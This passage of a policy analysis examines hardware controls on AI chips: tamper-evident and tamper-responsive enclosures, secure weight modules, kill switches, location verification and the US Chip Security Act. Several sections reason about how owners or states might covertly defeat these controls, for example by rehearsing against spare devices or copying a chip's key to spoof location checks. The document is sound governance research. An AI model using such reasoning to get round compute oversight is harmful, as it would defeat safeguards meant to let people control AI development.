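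Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a sealed rack can keep running after a few fail. If a tenth of the interruptions were permanent chip failures, a rack would lose about one chip a year. To last four years, it would need four or five spares on average, which would add about 6 per cent to the cost of the chips. They roughly guess that added costs become a significant burden at 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require the protection, and 20 per cent if it has high-level backing. Spares suit Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect through central switches, better than Google's grid arrangement, where a single failed chip makes it harder to route data.

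A bigger enclosure is also a more attractive target, since an attacker who defeats it gets all the chips inside. In the earlier payoff example under denial alone, a prize of 1 per chip would be far too small to justify tampering with chips one at a time, but a rack of 72 would be worth 72. If the methods cost the same as before, the quiet method would yield about 28 and the loud one about 9, so the attacker would tamper quietly. Attacking a rack may well cost more than attacking a chip, but only a much higher cost would cancel this effect. A bigger enclosure also has more surface where flaws can occur.

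Like IBM's card, a device with a tamper response needs a battery, which Petrie and Aarne would put either inside or outside the enclosure. An outside battery is easy to replace but also easy for an attacker to reach, while replacing an inside battery would mean opening the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators have a working life of only about three years, so this may be less of a problem than it is for a bank's security module. They also want protection to continue during shipping, and point out that some goods are already kept refrigerated throughout transit.

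### Why the roadmap starts with tamper evidence

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* ends with a roadmap for an outside research effort costing $10 million to $100 million. The first project is an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering but doesn't respond to it. Petrie and Aarne think that data centres could begin using one within one to three years, and that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take two to ten person-years. The rest of the roadmap covers the guarantee processor, a reliable way of recording what accelerators do, and software that checks those records against the rules. They estimate that these would take between about 40 and more than 80 person-years. The enclosure is therefore a small part of the work, but it would be a much larger part if the project tried to advance the state of the art in hardware security.

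The main reason for this order is speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into new accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the protected chips would have taken over between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres, and only a design that fits existing hardware could have met that date. O'Gara and colleagues also favour methods that work on existing chips, because every year of delay adds to the stock of unprotected ones.

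A tamper-evident enclosure is also simpler, since it probably doesn't need a battery or a way to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop stronger protection anyway, to keep their models from being stolen. They may be right, but a company worried about theft has little reason to pay for protection against its own tampering. An enclosure designed to keep thieves out might need substantial changes before it could also guard against the company that owns the chip.

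The first project would also study how technicians maintain AI data centres, because someone could use a repair as cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest both rules for controlled access and tests in which outside experts try to defeat the whole arrangement.

The designers have become more cautious about claiming that their devices can resist attacks by governments. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* described devices that would withstand tampering even by states. The 2025 overview keeps this as a goal, but Petrie and Aarne concede that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures". They find it hard to estimate how much it would cost such an attacker to compromise each additional device.

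That cost matters a great deal when the attacker is an owner trying to escape a rule, because escaping a licensing scheme could require altering thousands or millions of devices, while stealing a model may require defeating only one. If each alteration cost $100,000, a government could easily afford to steal a model, but altering 10,000 chips would cost $1 billion. Buying that many unprotected chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, if anyone would sell them.

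Petrie and Aarne also expect a state to put hundreds of specialists on a covert operation, and perhaps thousands on an open one. A state might help design the enclosures and deliberately leave a weakness in them. Petrie and Aarne think this may be very hard to rule out, particularly in parts too complex for a mathematical proof of security.

Because of these doubts, David Dalrymple, who came up with FlexHEG, and his co-authors conclude in the overview that early devices would probably need occasional inspections, and that inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations. Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would enforce the rules entirely on their own, without any authority needing to know who owned a chip or where it was. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because everyone would have to trust the physical protection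 to be almost flawless. So FlexHEG would at first depend on much the same inspectors as the schemes that rely on seals.

### Prototypes, funding and standards

Published work on prototypes is at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. This tests one way for a guarantee processor to monitor an accelerator, but not the enclosure. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a project led by the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman to combine Nvidia GPUs with separate security hardware, which protects stored data and checks that the environment is safe before it lets the GPU process anything critical. The project could show whether strong protection and a fast GPU can work together. It would not settle whether the protection could withstand tampering by the owner, because the person operating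 such a device would normally want it to stay secure.

Private donors have funded work aimed more directly at FlexHEG. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in expected grants. The largest, about $1.2 million, was for the engineering firm Amodo Design. TamperSec was due to receive $461,000, and Oregon State University $271,000. Vincent Immler of Oregon State, one of O'Gara's co-authors, helped to develop the PUF covers described earlier. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy offers between $2 million and $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and tests by simulated attackers. Even if Longview spent the full $10 million on FlexHEG, the two rounds together would barely exceed the bottom of the range in Petrie and Aarne's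 roadmap.

In 2025 the FlexHEG overview reported that no standard existed for tamper protection suited to AI chips. Standards work has since moved towards protecting AI models from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), meant for the most sensitive models, requires accelerators to protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. The accelerators would sit in shielded racks inside a secure building, with entrances designed to stop anyone from following an employee in.

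*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes meeting this kind of requirement with a secure weight module, which would be a sealed box containing both a model and the accelerator that runs it. Users could send it questions and receive answers, but no command would make it release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The AI industry leaders and officials who took part in the study ranked the module eighth among the most important priorities in AI security. It is much harder to build than a bank's security module because it has to hold a full-sized accelerator instead of a simple encryption chip. The proposal calls for the protection to slow the model by less than about 10 per cent.

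Gekker and colleagues note that the current American standard for cryptographic modules was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. So even the top certificate, level 4, doesn't settle whether an enclosure can protect the most valuable models. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. Ansari cites the same range for on-chip metering, so both figures may come from a single estimate.

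### What each design offers an attacker

How much these designs encourage concealing tampering depends on what attackers lose if the device or an inspector notices them, and what they gain if neither does. It also depends on whether a successful method works on other chips and whether anyone can later find out what happened.

| Design | Cost of a noticed attempt | Gain from an unnoticed one | What carries over to other chips | Record that survives |
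|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG with tamper evidence only | Whatever penalty people impose | Use without the rules, or false claims, until an inspection finds the damage | The method, but not the chip's key | Marks on the enclosure, perhaps video |
| FlexHEG that wipes its secrets | The ability to sign claims | False claims that others believe | The method, but not the chip's key | The device falls silent |
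| FlexHEG that also disables the chip | Every accelerator in the enclosure | Computing without the rules | The method, but not the chip's key | The device falls silent |
| Secure weight module | The module, which may belong to the victim | A copy of the model | The model itself, which runs on other hardware | Possibly signed error reports |

A government that doesn't care what inspectors find has no reason to hide its tampering from an enclosure that only records it. If the enclosure also permanently disables the chip, even a government that has openly left a treaty must keep the sensors from detecting its work. Petrie and Aarne recommend disablement for this kind of attacker, but they don't discuss how it might affect the attacker's choice of method. This isn't a reason to reject disablement, since without it the same government could remove the rules openly. But how often the device detects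 covert methods then matters most against the attackers who are best able to develop them.

Wiping the secrets hurts a developer who cheats covertly more than one who cheats openly. The FlexHEG overview describes how a developer can prove that it has not trained a forbidden model by accounting for everything its chips have done and showing that this adds up to their full capacity. A chip without its signing key can't contribute to that total, so the developer can't account for its share of the capacity.

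Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre have lost their keys. The owner can't account for 1 per cent of its capacity, and might claim that the chips are broken. The forbidden training run in the earlier example of Shavit's scheme used 3,800 chips for 30 days. With 1,000 chips, the owner could finish the same run in about four months. Petrie and Aarne expect a company facing random inspections either to tamper in a way that is hard to detect or to tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report as lost.

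The secure weight module has a different weakness, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. If several modules hold the same model and each detects 90 per cent of attempts, an attacker who can make 22 independent attempts has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one copy. Wiping a module can't protect the copies in the others. The best defence is to stop the attacker after the first few failures, which requires someone to notice that a module has shut down and work out why. Gekker and colleagues also warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model from its answers alone. Someone who finds the enclosure too difficult to breach might try this instead, and their questions could look much like ordinary use.

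For every FlexHEG version, the method of attack carries over to other chips even though the keys don't. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs of AI chips so that a successful method works on only some of them. If a method costs $20 million to develop and works on 10,000 identical chips, it costs $2,000 per chip. If the chips came in five designs and each needed its own method at the same price, the cost would rise to $10,000 per chip. Varying the designs conflicts with the FlexHEG overview's preference for a standardised guarantee processor with a public design. A shared public design is easier for rival governments to check and trust, but it gives attackers a single target to study.

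O'Gara and colleagues also count on the rapid replacement of AI chips. If each new generation fixes the weaknesses of the last, attackers have to start again each time. If a chip were used for three years, a method that took two years to find would be useful for only one. However, a manufacturer can fix a weakness deliberately only if it knows about it. A method that attackers have kept secret may still work on the next generation, so replacement gives them another reason to avoid being noticed.

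This makes the survival of a record important, but the proposals barely address it. A missing "all OK" signal shows only when a device went silent. Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to store months of logs, but these describe the accelerator's work, and a tamper response that deletes all data might delete them too. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a secure weight module could issue signed error reports for maintenance, without saying whether these should survive a tamper response. O'Gara and colleagues list many ways to detect and respond to tampering, but don't explain how investigators would tell an attack from a false alarm after a chip had destroyed itself.

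Petrie and Aarne come closest to the problem of rehearsal in an appendix about network traffic. They suggest that guarantee processors could check a random sample of the messages they exchange and slow the accelerator down when one fails the check. If the slowdown were immediate, an attacker could use a spare device to learn which alterations were caught, so Petrie and Aarne propose making the response partly unpredictable. An enclosure that wipes or disables its chip also gives an attacker immediate feedback, but they don't consider what someone with a supply of spare enclosures might learn from it. An unpredictable response wouldn't work for an enclosure, because the device has to erase its keys before the attacker can reach them.

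## Who controls the shutdown, and what law and industry have adopted

The FlexHEG design isolates the tamper response from anything that accepts outside messages, so only the enclosure's own sensors can trigger it. The IBM 4758 also uses this approach, called local triggering. With remote triggering, the maker or a government can stop a device that nobody has tampered with, either by sending a command or by declining to renew an operating licence.

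False alarms from local sensors usually affect one device at a time, so an owner can prepare by keeping spares. A remote shutdown can stop every chip on the same day, including spares of the same make. This can happen for reasons unrelated to the owner, such as a diplomatic dispute or a stolen signing key.

An owner with no wish to break any rule may therefore come out ahead by disabling the mechanism, just as an owner facing frequent false alarms might. Let *g* be the chance that someone will shut the chip down remotely during its life. With the cost of the attempt *c*, the chance of detection *d* and the loss *L* as before, disabling pays if:

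*gL* > *dL* + *c*

With a $30,000 chip, a cost of $1,500 and a 20 per cent chance of detection, *g* has to exceed 25 per cent, or about 5.6 per cent a year over five years. Most owners would put the risk far lower, but a Chinese company buying American chips during a trade dispute might not.

A nervous but honest owner who removed the switch would hide the work as carefully as a cheat would, and an inspector who found it would have trouble telling the two owners apart. Honest owners could also pay for the development of removal tools, because anyone who found a way to remove the switch without being detected could sell it to them as well as to cheats.

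### Trains that would not start

A dispute in Poland shows how this distrust can arise. In 2022, several trains built by the Polish manufacturer Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, serviced them. SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out why. At a hackers' congress in Hamburg in December 2023, the researchers reported that the trains' software contained the coordinates of rival workshops and kept a train from starting if it had spent several days at one of them. They also found an undocumented way to release this lock from the driver's cab.

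Newag denies any wrongdoing, says it put no such locks in its software, and has suggested that someone else interfered with the trains. The researchers say they did not modify the software. At the same congress a year later, in December 2024, they said Newag was suing them for copyright infringement and unfair competition. A ruling that they had infringed copyright would not by itself settle who wrote the code for the locks.

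If the researchers are right, these trains locked themselves without needing a command, under conditions the maker had chosen and hadn't told the owner about. A locally triggered shutdown is therefore reassuring only if owners can find out what sets it off. That is a good reason to publish the design, as FlexHEG's designers intend to do.

The case also complicates the argument for tamper responses, because they protect a hidden lock as effectively as a legitimate one. SPS had trains that wouldn't run and no explanation, so it was reasonable to pay outside researchers to examine the control software. If the computers had erased themselves when the researchers started probing, nobody would have learned what was in them.

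### The H20 and the argument over kill switches

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip it sold in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia responded in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to abandon proposals for tracking or disabling chips through hardware. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It particularly objects to built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent.

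Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this, since it needed Chinese customers to believe that nobody in Washington could turn off their chips. The argument may still be right, because anyone who steals the authority to stop a chip can stop every chip that recognises it, and Nvidia's GPUs run in hospitals and air-traffic systems as well as in AI data centres.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* draws a comparison with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and to which it would have held spare keys. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a serious design flaw that let users keep the encryption while cutting out the government's access, so an owner could quietly defeat the control and go on using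 the product. The centre describes the flaw slightly differently, as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor, which is less relevant to concealed tampering.

Supporters of on-chip controls reply that tracking and disabling are separate functions, which Nvidia's 2025 post treated as one. A chip can report its location without letting the recipient disable it. They also argue that a control doesn't need a backdoor. Petrie's embedded design stores no secret on the chip, though it still depends on the licence issuer keeping its own keys safe. A tamper response triggered locally accepts no remote command that an attacker could send.

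### When several governments share the switch

China would object to an American licence issuer even if the issuer's keys were perfectly safe. Ansari lists sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. A country that runs its hospitals and army on chips that need foreign permission gives another government leverage over both. Several of the international proposals he surveys would place control in shared institutions. One, by Haydn Belfield, combines an agency modelled on the IAEA with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

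Petrie's suggestion that several parties should have to cooperate to use the signing keys could be extended to governments. How many signatures to require depends on whether a signature keeps the chips running or stops them. Suppose five governments share control:

| Signatures required | To stop chips by withholding a licence | To stop chips by command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five must refuse | Any one can do it |
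| 3 | Any three must refuse | Any three must agree |
| 5 | Any one can do it | All five must agree |

Requiring unanimity protects owners against a shutdown command, but under a licensing scheme it lets any one government shut the hardware down by refusing to sign. It also makes the service fragile. If each of the five governments' signing offices is available 99 per cent of the time, and outages are independent, all five are available only about 95 per cent of the time, while at least three are available 99.999 per cent of the time.

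A three-of-five vote among governments looks like the sensible choice for licences, but if three of the five are close allies, the other two will see little difference from a switch that one country controls. Local triggering avoids this problem because no government has a vote after the chip leaves the factory. However, it can't stop a chip that was smuggled without being opened, which is the case that worries American legislators most.

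### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act is the main American bill on the subject. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported to, or moved within, foreign countries. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to destinations of concern.

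That provision requires diversion to be detectable. It doesn't require a chip to stop, slow down or erase anything when someone diverts or tampers with it. The bill also limits the department to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, and tamper-responsive AI accelerators don't exist yet, so the provision could hardly require them.

The chip itself does not have to do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, attestations by companies, or signals that reveal a chip's location as the options. The last is the toughest because the GPU would have to signal when it comes online.

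Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the act mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, and "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, but the Commerce Department would have to add them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, prosecutors allege that defendants in one smuggling case prepared for visitors by staging dummy servers in a warehouse and moving labels between machines. The chips in that case had no tamper response, so automatic shutdown can't have motivated the alleged concealment.

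The Senate bill, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, has the clearest language on tampering. It requires export licence holders to report credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the place named in the application, has gone to a different user, or "has been subjected to tampering or an attempt at tampering". Tampering here includes efforts to disable, spoof or circumvent the location check, so it covers software methods as well as physical interference. The bill also requires an assessment, within a year, of secondary requirements for chip security, which could later include stronger hardware.

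CBO's cost estimate for the House bill, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projects that the government would spend about $12 million through 2031. That is far too little to pay for the 232 inspectors in Shavit's worldwide scheme, so exporters and their customers would presumably do most of the checking.

### The defence bill

Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Act was one of three chip measures that legislators were trying to include, and that Beijing denounced the package. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described the three as candidates for inclusion.

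On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach them, which removed the last obstacle in the negotiations. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the full text could appear within days. As of 4 December the Act was not law, and its final wording could differ from the committee's version.

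The chip industry had opposed it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had said otherwise in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that they "never put anything in writing" but reacted to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

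Foster's account is one side's version of an unrecorded conversation, and he has an interest in getting his bill passed. The two statements also may not conflict. Nvidia's engineers may well be able to make a chip report roughly where it is, while the association doubts that the report would withstand a determined smuggler. Foster plans to introduce another bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence, which someone would verify before the chip could connect. Unlike the present Act, that bill would create the kind of remote shutdown that Nvidia rejected in 2025.

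### What Nvidia now asks of overseas clouds

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there, and will apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide.

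The announcement concerns verification and doesn't contradict Nvidia's stand against kill switches. But it makes a previously optional tool mandatory for some customers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip no more than 100*t* kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, can't answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. An owner can add delay, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and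 Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to identify most countries but not a particular building. The checks also can't show who is using the chip, which matters if the user is renting it from abroad.

A location check uses timing to prove where an answer came from, and relies solely on the chip's secret key to prove that the chip sent it. Someone who had copied the key could have another machine answer from the permitted place. So the more a government relies on location checks, the more valuable a chip's key becomes to a smuggler, and the more useful it would be for the chip to erase that key when someone opens it. The Act would establish location checks but not key erasure.

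Honest customers also bear some of the burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, who worries that the new American rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He would still adopt the Fleet Intelligence software if it helped his customers get approval for GPUs. Access to the chips is worth running an extra program, but customers would be less willing to accept a shutdown that Washington could trigger.

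### A duty to report

A duty to report tampering is meant to provide information that can't be obtained from a chip that has stopped responding. In the Senate text, the duty falls on the holder of the export licence, who may not be the person who tampered, so it differs from the self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell analysed. An exporter that reports a customer may lose that customer's business and have trouble getting its next licence. It therefore has a reason to withhold what it knows, and a stronger reason to avoid finding out, because the duty applies only once it has credible information.

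Suppose an exporter thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a customer has diverted its chips, and a conclusive check costs $50,000. If the check finds diversion, the exporter has to report it and loses $10 million in future sales. Checking therefore costs $550,000 on average. If the exporter doesn't check, the government discovers one diversion in ten on its own and fines the exporter for negligence. The fine would have to exceed $110 million to make checking cheaper than not checking. If regulators treated prompt reports leniently enough to cut the cost of reporting to $1 million, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough.

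Punishing knowing concealment more harshly doesn't solve this. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would count it against a company if the company deliberately chose not to disclose a significant violation. This makes it riskier to discover tampering and say nothing, but a company that never looked hasn't made that choice. Software that checks location on a schedule works better because nobody has to choose to look. It helps most if the results go to someone other than the owner. Under Nvidia's plan, operators hold the data and the bureau sees it through audits, so an operator could know that a chip was missing months before anyone else did.

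The duty can also discourage owners from telling their suppliers about tampering. For example, a cloud company might catch a technician trying and failing to disable the location check on three chips. A report would show designers what he tried. But if the company tells its supplier, the supplier has to tell the government, and the company's next order may be at risk. Dismissing the technician and scrapping the chips costs about $90,000 and attracts no attention. The duty covers failed attempts, but they are the easiest to hide. A rule could protect companies from losing approval over attempts they stopped and promptly reported. It would let very little wrongdoing go unpunished, since the company in this example did nothing wrong.

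Regulators would also have to decide whether a chip that stops responding counts as credible information. If 5 per cent of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers failed in a year for ordinary reasons, reporting every unresponsive chip would produce 5,000 reports, or about 14 a day, nearly all of them involving no tampering. If an unresponsive chip never counted, an owner whose chip had erased its keys during an attack could call it a breakdown and report nothing. Requiring owners to keep dead chips for random examination would make that excuse riskier without requiring a report for every failure. An inspection scheme would need that requirement anyway.
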